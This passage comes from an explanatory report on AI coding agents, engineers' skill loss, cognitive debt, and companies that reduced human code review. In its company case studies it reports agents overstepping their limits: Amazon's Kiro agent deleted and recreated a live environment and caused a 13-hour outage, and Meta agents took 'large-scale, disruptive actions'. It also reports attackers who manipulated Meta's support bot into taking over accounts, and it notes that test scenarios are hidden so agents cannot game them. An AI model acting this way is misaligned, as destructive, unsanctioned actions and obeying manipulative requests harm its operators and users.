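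AI saved these participants about ten minutes of programming, and searching for errors then took them 30 seconds longer. That is worthwhile if somebody catches the errors they missed, but they didn't use the saved time to check the code. They ran the tests and reread the task about as often whether or not they had used AI. Ten said they had checked the generated code only superficially, and one called the consequences "a problem for my future self".

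Some experiments find no loss of understanding. Oertel and colleagues cite one with 21 people in which understanding was about the same with and without AI, and another with 15 in which GitHub Copilot improved performance but made no difference to understanding. In the second, people who checked the AI's work often understood the code better.

None of these experiments randomly assigned people to read or not to read the same AI-written code, the comparison that matters most for the criteria. The closest evidence is a correlation from *Is This Code Mine?* (2026), which surveyed 33 students who had built software with agents. Of these students, 58% said they could not explain the code to a colleague, and 55% said they could not modify it without the agent. Students who had read more of the agent's code reported knowing it better (a correlation of 0.35), and the link was stronger for those who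 had written a larger share themselves (0.49). Reading probably helps, but keen or able students may both read more and know more.

People may also feel less responsible for code they didn't write. In an experiment described in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 44.6% of their code their own on average, compared with 80.8% for students who didn't use it. An employer such as Zapier, which wants people to stay accountable for what they delegate, may be asking them to answer for code they don't consider their own.

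### Experienced engineers who stop practising

An engineer who has debugged payment code for ten years could lose that skill, but nobody appears to have measured such a loss in programmers. He and colleagues cite research for the claim that sustained reliance on AI can erode the ability to check its work, but their own data don't test it. Oertel and colleagues mention a study that linked habitual use of satellite navigation to worse spatial memory. The analogy is reasonable, but reading code draws on many more skills than navigation does.

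The students with stronger backgrounds understood agent-written code better, so an experienced engineer who starts using agents presumably keeps her advantage at first. If that advantage fades over several years, the decline won't show in her output, because agents let weaker programmers submit equally good code. She may discover it only when an agent fails at a difficult task and she has to take over.

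### When nobody on the team knows the code

A team can also stop understanding its own software while every member remains a good programmer. Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, calls this cognitive debt, the erosion of a team's shared understanding of a system over time. In one of her examples, a student team building a software product for a course had stalled by week eight because simple changes were breaking things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but when Storey talked to them, nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to work together.

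Storey distinguishes cognitive debt from technical debt, which is poor code that makes later changes harder, and from intent debt, which is a lack of written goals and reasons. Suppose the online shop's payment retry first asks the bank whether the original payment went through. If the code is poorly written and hard to change, the shop has technical debt. If nobody at the shop knows how the retry works, it has cognitive debt. If nobody wrote down that the retry must never charge an order twice, it has intent debt, and the next agent that tidies the code may remove the check.

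Cognitive debt can build up even when the code works, so the low revert rate at the company with the doubling target is not evidence against it. A better agent doesn't prevent it either, because people have fewer reasons to open the code when the agent makes fewer mistakes, and they have more code to understand if it also writes faster.

Teams don't need to understand all of their code. Storey points out that software development has never required any one person to understand a whole system, and programmers were copying solutions they didn't understand from websites long before agents existed. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) allows for this by defining cognitive debt as the gap between the understanding a team has and the understanding its work requires. A team needs to know almost nothing about how its button labels work but a lot about its payment code, especially when the checkout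 fails. Developers interviewed for *Beyond the Commit* (2026) felt that deep knowledge of their code helped them fix such problems faster.

Storey recommends human review partly because it spreads knowledge. She also suggests that developers explain to one another code they did not write, or have an agent rebuild a feature differently so that the team can relearn it. She warns against letting AI write all the explanations, since a team can have complete documentation that nobody has absorbed.

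The evidence that unread code causes cognitive debt is thin. Storey's student team is one anecdote, and student projects also fell apart in week eight before AI. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that reviewers of AI-written pull requests more often paused because they were unsure who owned the change, but the survey did not track the code afterward. The experiments tested individuals on small programs within an hour or two of writing them.

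Teams may also not notice the problem themselves. Storey cites research in which people who accepted AI output with little scrutiny became more confident even when the output was wrong. Participants in the experiment by Oertel and colleagues judged themselves somewhat more accurately, since those who rated their understanding of the code higher did find errors faster. But 18 of the 33 who gave ratings said they understood their AI-assisted code exactly as well as their handwritten code, although participants on average found fewer errors in the AI-assisted code. A manager could watch for the warning signs Storey lists, such as changes with surprising effects, newcomers who take unusually long to become useful, and dependence on one or two people who still understand the system.

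### Skills that agents may replace

Hardly any programmers today can read the machine instructions that a compiler produces from their code, and few employers mind. Knowing how to debug Trio code may soon be just as unnecessary. Shen and Tamkin partly agree. They left code writing out of their quiz and expect remembering syntax to matter less than designing systems.

The comparison with compilers is weaker for judging whether code does what someone wanted. A compiler translates exact instructions, while an agent has to interpret a request such as "retry the payment once". Someone has to notice that this request leaves open what to do if the bank has already taken the money.

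Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, tested what agents still find difficult. Six agents were nearly perfect on most editing tasks, even with up to 200 functions to change, because they could write small programs to find and alter the right lines. They did worse when they had to compare two blocks of code, move the shared logic into one place and preserve every difference, and they failed more often when there was more code to compare. They relied too much on names and struggled with differences of a single line. At the online shop, for example, the line that prevents a second charge might be the only difference between the code for cards and the code for gift vouchers.

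In that test, the agents were weakest at understanding code, a skill engineers practise less when they stop reading code. The models included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and newer ones may already do better. If agents eventually need no checking at all, the loss of engineers' skills won't harm employers. It is a problem while agents are right nearly every time but still need some checking, because the failures left for people are the most difficult ones, and the people who must deal with them have had the least practice. An employer that lets its engineers' skills lapse now is betting that this period will be short, though nobody knows how long it will last.

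### Review as practice

Engineers who no longer write code could keep their skills by reviewing it. The best evidence for this is that people get better at review. In the Microsoft study by Czerwonka and colleagues, the share of a reviewer's comments that authors found useful doubled by the third review of the same code. The smallest gap between Shen and Tamkin's two groups was in code reading, which both had practised during the tasks. The participants who generated code and then questioned the assistant about it had the highest average of any group, but there were only two of them.

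But reviewing may not replace everything that writing teaches. The people without AI seem to have learned debugging by getting stuck, and someone reading code that already works gets stuck less often. Seven of Oertel and colleagues' participants avoid AI when learning something new or working on hobby projects. An employer could therefore have newcomers write some code by hand, or diagnose an agent's failures themselves before asking it for a fix.

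Engineers learn from review only if they actually do it. At the company with the doubling target, most of the extra reviews were silent approvals, which may have provided little practice. An employer can't count on review to preserve its engineers' skills if it rates them lower for time spent reading code. Shen told Scientific American that the aim "shouldn't be to use AI to avoid cognitive effort", but counting merged changes rewards engineers for avoiding it.

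### One hour and several years

A quiz taken right after a 35-minute task is weak evidence of how good an engineer will be in five years, and Anthropic concedes that the trial doesn't settle this. An engineer who uses Trio at work will return to it many times and may catch up within a month, but if she asks the agent every time, the gap could grow. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains that such questions remain open because experiments can measure learning only on a small scale, and usage data, which cover huge numbers of people, don't show what anyone has learned. The paper does not claim that AI is already eroding learning on a large scale.

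*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), the longest follow-up, tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for programming practice and contests, from 2018 to 2025. It looked for signs in their records that AI had replaced practice. For most users, stronger signs of this were associated with slower improvement. This is consistent with the experiments, but people who had stopped improving for other reasons may have then turned to AI. Solving contest puzzles also differs from maintaining a payment system, where much of the skill lies in knowing the particular code.

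Users who had qualified for two elite international contests showed no such slowdown. Among recent entrants to one of them, those whose records had shifted more towards the same signs even did better without AI. This is probably because qualifying for these contests selects people who use AI to practise more effectively. Two programmers can therefore produce the same AI-assisted work but have learned very different amounts, and an employer would need to test them without AI to find out who had learned more.

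## Companies that cut back human review, and what followed

The experiments on skill lasted an hour or two, but some companies have now worked for months with people reading less of the code. Several did so without planning to, because agents produced more code than staff could check and nobody decided which code to leave unreviewed. Others deliberately chose which reviews to drop and what would replace them.

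If a team's checkout fails because the team stopped reading its code, that case shows that skipping review can cause a failure, but not how often it does. Suppose 1,000 companies cut back review and 50 of them have a serious outage within a year, while 40 out of another 1,000 that kept reviewing also have one. Reporters could write 50 accurate and alarming articles about the first group, although cutting review explains only about ten of the outages. Nobody would write about the 950 companies that had no serious outage. Success stories have the opposite bias, because engineers seldom give conference talks about schemes their employers dropped.

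### More code and more incidents at Meta

Meta is the biggest case of drift. Katie Paul's investigation for Reuters, *Mark Zuckerberg had a bold plan to replace Meta staff with AI* (2026), describes Project OT (Organisation Transformation), which the company's leaders devised in January 2026. The plan was for AI to take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and executives explored shrinking many teams by as much as 60%.

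The Next Web's *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (2026) relays Paul's findings that code changes to Meta's internal platforms and infrastructure rose 220% in a year, while changes that reached users as new or upgraded features rose 36%. Both figures come from a June post by Bosworth, the chief technology officer. Paul also found that major technical and security incidents, including service disruptions and possible data leaks, rose 40%, and the time staff spent on them rose 70%. TechSpot gives the same four figures. Meta declined to comment on them.

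Meta made 3.2 times as many code changes as a year earlier and had 1.4 times as many incidents. Incidents per change therefore fell by about 56%, but incidents per new feature rose by about 3%. The second ratio probably matters more to users, who notice features and outages but never see an internal change. Both ratios are rough, because the counts may cover different systems and agents may split a job into more changes than a person would. The average incident also took about 21% more staff time, either because incidents had become worse or because the people who understood the failing code had gone.

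Meta laid off about 8,000 employees on May 20, and a source told NPR that another 7,000 were moving to AI projects (*Meta slashes 8,000 jobs as it pivots towards AI*, 2026). Gergely Orosz writes in *Meta wanted to reduce teams by 60% because of AI* that, in addition to the layoffs, infrastructure and product teams had 20–30% of their engineers moved to producing training data. He spoke to teams that had lost key engineers who knew things nobody else did. Favourable answers in Meta's staff survey fell from 74% to 55%.

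By June at least 11 units had also reorganised into "pods", which Meta's plan set at three to five people. Orosz thinks a healthy on-call rota needs at least six engineers. Small pods also make review harder. If one person in a pod of three is on holiday, only one colleague is left to read each change.

Some of the trouble came before the layoffs, so they can't explain all of it. Infrastructure teams reported "reliability warning signs" in March. In April an internal post described unchecked agents performing "large-scale, disruptive actions that humans are unlikely to execute". Those actions may or may not have involved code that somebody could have read beforehand.

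The most embarrassing failure is even harder to link to reduced code review. In June, hackers used Meta's AI support bot to take over Instagram accounts, including the dormant Obama White House account. According to Orosz, they only had to ask the bot to replace the email address on the account. A good reviewer might have asked what stopped the bot from doing this for strangers, but none of these reports traces the flaw to unreviewed code.

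Meta deliberately let low-risk changes go ahead without waiting for a reviewer, through RADAR, while reviewers elsewhere in the company fell behind. The company-wide incident figures don't distinguish between these two situations or include the share of Meta's code that went unread.

Employees who feared that agents would replace them had a clear motive to pass bad numbers to a reporter. Bosworth had less motive because he had once told staff to use tokens without limit, although by June Meta was also trying to cut its AI bill. His figures are probably right. The cause of the incidents is much less certain, and too little review is only one of several plausible explanations.

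### Amazon's outages and the disputed sign-off rule

Amazon had trouble twice, and press accounts tend to run the two together.

In December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let its coding agent Kiro change a system that customers use to work out their costs. The agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the service was down for 13 hours. *Are AI agents actually slowing us down?* (Orosz, 2026) quotes this account from the *Financial Times*. Amazon blamed a misconfigured role, meaning that someone had set the access permissions wrongly. It told GeekWire that the mistake could have happened with any tool or by hand, and that no customer had enquired about the disruption. But a senior employee said, according to The Stack, that engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention, and that the resulting outages were "small but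 entirely foreseeable".

Reading code before a merge would probably not have helped, because the damage came from an action on a live system. Somebody had to stop the agent before it acted. Amazon's remedy is consistent with this, since it made peer review mandatory for access to production, the systems customers use. The Stack notes that the company didn't explain who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents.

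The second group of outages hit Amazon's retail website. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* describes several failures within one week of March 2026, including one that blocked checkout, account access and pricing for six hours. Tech Trenches' blog post *Green All the Way Down* gives a figure of 6.3 million lost orders, which is harder to trace.

Dave Treadwell, a senior vice-president, then asked staff to attend a weekly operations meeting that is normally optional. The briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a "trend of incidents", along with new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards. Treadwell added that junior and mid-level engineers would need a more senior engineer to sign off any AI-assisted change. Fortune, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that the reference to AI-assisted changes was deleted from the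 note before the meeting. The *Financial Times* had seen both versions.

Amazon, however, says the outages were unrelated and none involved AI-written code. It says only one involved an AI tool, when an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The note and the rebuttal could both describe the same incident accurately, because an engineer who types a change by hand on an agent's advice has made an AI-assisted change without any AI-written code. They still conflict on whether there was a trend. Amazon sells Kiro, so it has an interest in denying one. But staff who draft a note before a meeting may be guessing at causes, and outsiders can't tell whether a deleted claim was a wrong guess or an inconvenient fact.

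The sign-off rule is in dispute too. Amazon told Fortune that it does not require junior and mid-level engineers to get senior approval for AI-assisted changes. Perhaps Treadwell proposed the rule and the company never applied it, or applied it only to some teams. The rule would have taken up much of senior engineers' time. If a senior engineer covers three colleagues who each submit nine changes a day, and spends 20 minutes reading each change, she needs nine hours a day for review. She would soon be approving changes without a comment, like the reviewers in the study by He and colleagues. The rule also depends on engineers admitting which changes involved AI, and the need for senior approval gives them a new reason not to admit it.

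The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages* describes a temporary programme of "controlled friction" that slowed changes to about 335 systems that directly affect shoppers, including ordering and payments. This is better than a rule for all AI-assisted code because it puts the extra checking where a missed defect does the most harm, and treats changes the same way whether a person or an AI wrote them.

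As at Meta, job cuts make the cause of the problems harder to identify. Several Amazon engineers told the Financial Times that they were handling more urgent incidents each day because of layoffs (*Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*). A smaller team does have less time to review changes and repair them, though engineers who had lost colleagues might be inclined to blame the layoffs.

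Some missed faults do little harm. Orosz noticed that the claude.ai website was deleting the first words people typed, because the page reset its text box about a second after it appeared. Every paying customer could run into this on every visit. Anthropic, where Claude writes most of the code, fixed the bug within three days of his public complaint. A reviewer reading the code could easily have missed the timing problem, but anyone who opened the page and typed would have found it. Orosz thinks it made business sense for Anthropic to work fast and accept middling quality, and for a text box he is probably right. He doesn't extend the argument to Amazon, whose cloud customers pay for reliability.

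### An engineer who crashed the product twice

Orosz holds engineers responsible when an agent causes an outage, just as they would be if they had brought down a server by deleting two lines in a text editor. He adds that companies such as Amazon heavily encourage engineers to use agents for as much work as possible, which leads to overuse. Cal Newport's *On AI Coding and Its Discontents* (August 2026) describes an engineer caught between this responsibility and the pressure to use agents.

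A senior engineer in Silicon Valley wrote enthusiastically to Newport in January. He had given up his usual programming software, worked only through Claude Code, and guessed that a week's task now took him two days. Months later he wrote again. Features he had generated with the agent had crashed his company's product twice, and his boss had told him he would lose his job if it crashed a third time. "I've never had quality issues like this before in my career," he wrote.

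He knew he should review the code carefully, but he found code he hadn't written hard to understand, so it was "easy to just blow it off", especially while everyone was trying to work ten times as fast. He now writes most of his code by hand and uses AI only for narrow jobs such as tests and throwaway scripts.

At this company, the engineer was first pressured to work faster and later penalized for defects. He connects the pressure to skipped review, but he doesn't say that he left the code for those two features unread, and Newport gives no details of the bugs. The engineer was also producing more. If he really did five days' work in two, he would have shipped two and a half times as many features, and he would have had more crashes even if the crash rate per feature had stayed the same.

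The threat of dismissal may have made the engineer too cautious. In the earlier example, reading a change was worthwhile for the firm once the chance of a defect exceeded 1.2%. If the next defect would cost the engineer a job worth $200,000 to him, reading is worthwhile for him once the chance exceeds 0.12%. He would then check changes that his employer would rather he merged unread, or stop using the agent on work it does well. A boss who wanted him to trust the agent as much as its work warranted could have asked, after the first crash, which kinds of feature he was still checking.

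People who replied to Newport's post reported very different results. One developer used Claude Code on complicated reinsurance software and had to redo most of the work, including a large change that fixed one case and broke all the others. Another, who mostly starts new projects, has one company's agent review code written by another company's agent. The resulting software runs without trouble, and some of it earns money. Both developers may be judging the same tools correctly, because mistakes in a new project with few users do less harm, and there is less old code for an agent to misunderstand.

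A former manager who had returned to programming fixed a difficult bug with Claude Fable, spent several days reading the code before submitting it, and easily got it through a strict peer review. A week later they could barely explain the fix to their manager, and they decided to go back to writing code by hand. This is one person's memory of one bug, but it suggests that careful reading can catch defects without teaching the reader how the code works.

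Newport has written books praising concentrated work, so sceptics of AI coding are more likely than others to write to him and comment on his site. The engineer he cites is harder to dismiss, because he was enthusiastic about AI coding at first and had nothing to gain by admitting that he broke the product.

### Risk scores at Duolingo

In a conference talk, *Teaching Engineers, Trusting AI*, Deitke (2026) describes how the language-learning company Duolingo redesigned its review process to include a bot that assesses the risk of each pull request. For changes that the company considers safe enough, the bot's assessment replaces review by a colleague. The time to merge a pull request fell from 18 hours to 12, reportedly without an increase in defects.

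The sorting alone could have cut the merge time by a third, from 18 hours to 12, even if nobody worked faster. If those figures are averages, and a third of changes began to merge immediately while the rest still waited 18 hours, the new average would be exactly 12. That would still be a benefit, because engineers would get their trivial changes merged at once and reviewers would have more time for the other two thirds.

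The claim about defects is harder to assess. Suppose 1% of changes caused a defect before Duolingo began using the bot, and the company compared 1,000 changes from before with 1,000 from after. If the bot had no effect, Duolingo would expect about ten defects in each group, and it could easily mistake a real rise to 15 for chance. A language app can also tolerate more mistakes than a bank can.

Deitke gives much of the credit to the AI workshops that Duolingo ran for its engineers alongside the new process. The workshops may have improved how engineers instruct agents, so a company that installed only the bot might get worse results. People also tend to give talks about projects that went well. But the result is believable, because Meta reports something similar for the far larger number of changes that went through RADAR.

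### A client that made human review optional

Atomic Object is a software consultancy whose developers work in clients' teams. In Atomic Object's *Here’s What I’m Learning from a New Policy on AI Code Review*, one of them describes a client's decision that approval from an AI tool was enough to merge a change. The team worried about AI slop and about requirements that nobody would check any more, so within days it agreed on some norms:

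- Everyone would still receive a notification of every pull request.
- A person would always review changes to data models and to APIs, the interfaces through which programs call each other, because mistakes there are the hardest to undo.
- For other substantial changes, the author would decide whether to wait for a human reviewer.
- The team would improve its automated tests, which had gaps and often failed for no good reason.

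This plan was sensible and, on paper, close to calibrated trust, but it lasted only a few weeks. A couple of months later, in Atomic Object's *Here's What Happened When I Revisited Our Code Review Experiment*, the same developer reports that the team had stopped sharing pull requests and asking for reviewers, even on the risky changes. Nobody had made time for the tests either. Pressure to deliver had grown, and following the norms was optional.

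Practice had drifted from the planned process, much as the multitask model would predict, because the client wanted output and nobody was rewarded for reviewing a colleague's API change. Under Duolingo's process, a program at least assesses every change, even in a busy week. An employer that wants people to read certain code should probably have its software block the merge until they approve it, though approval doesn't guarantee that they read it.

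The code may not have suffered much. The developer found the AI reviewers good at catching bugs and decent at checking business requirements when the tickets were well written. But they missed improvements, such as a chance to simplify the code or a colleague's existing solution to the same problem. The team worked remotely and held calls to make up for the missing reviews, but its members soon ran out of things to discuss because they no longer knew what the others were doing. Storey would call that the beginning of cognitive debt, though the developer left before anyone could see whether it made later changes harder.

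These posts are unusually trustworthy for a company blog because the developer loves reviewing code and expected to dislike the policy, yet praises the bots and does not conclude that optional review is bad. The developer has since worked under a similar policy in a smaller team that shares an office, where it has been more manageable because people see each other's work anyway. The posts contain no defect counts, so the description of the bots as "good at catching bugs" is an impression from someone who was no longer reading most of the code.

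### StrongDM's ban on reading code

StrongDM, which makes software that controls access to companies' systems, went further than any of the others. In 2025, one of its teams banned people from both writing and reviewing code.

Instead of having people read the code, the team tests it against scenarios, which describe what a user should be able to do with the finished software. The team hides the scenarios from the coding agents so that they can't write code just to pass. A model then estimates how often the software's behaviour would satisfy the user. The team also had agents build imitations of outside services such as Slack and Okta, so that it could run the scenarios thousands of times without disturbing anyone.

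This answers one of the main objections to tests that agents write for themselves, because the agent's misreading of the request no longer carries over into the tests. It moves the human effort to the scenarios and the imitations. The imitation bank would expose the online shop's double charge only if it sometimes took the money and then dropped the connection, so somebody has to know that this happens with real banks.

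The approach is also expensive. The team suggested that each engineer should use at least $1,000 worth of tokens a day, which would pay for more than eight hours of code reading at the $120 an hour in the earlier example. It may still be good value if the agents build far more than an engineer could in that time, especially since token prices are falling and engineers' pay is not. However, this account comes from StrongDM itself, and such a bold rule brings the company attention whether or not it works.

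### Honeycomb's decision to review more

A team at Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring other software, faced the same surge in agent-written code and decided to spend more time on review. Honeycomb's *Embracing the Code Review Bottleneck* explains why. Engineers in the same time zone approved each other's work quickly while the rest fell behind. Whoever was reviewing tended to get stuck in that role, because colleagues waiting for approval started another task. An employer that counted merged changes would have rated the reviewers below the people whose work they checked.

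From February 2026, colleagues reviewed the plan and the prompt before the agent wrote anything, then reviewed the code before it was merged. Large tasks involved the whole team, while some small ones needed only one other person. Claude followed instructions stored with the code to take every task through the same steps, and it gave some of the feedback automatically.

A colleague who spots the gap in the payment retry while reviewing the plan can fix it there in a minute. The gap is harder to see once the agent has written 200 lines that pass their tests.

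The engineer who wrote the post reports that teammates became more aware of each other's work and that the team did not seem to slow down, though the post contains no measurements. The team later relaxed the process because straightforward tasks didn't need such heavy planning, and engineers now decide for themselves when to use it. Atomic Object's client also left that choice to engineers, who stopped asking for reviews altogether. Honeycomb's process may have survived in a lighter form because the team had agreed on it together and kept to it long enough to see some benefit.

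Honeycomb sells tools for understanding complicated systems, so it benefits from a story about the value of understanding. The post's author, who claims to be "one of the most dissentious engineers" at the company on the subject of AI, also had personal reasons to like the result. Yet the author admits that even with all that reviewing, parts of the code are more brittle than people would have made them, and some of the tests have become hard to maintain without AI. Neither the company nor the author had any reason to invent these problems.
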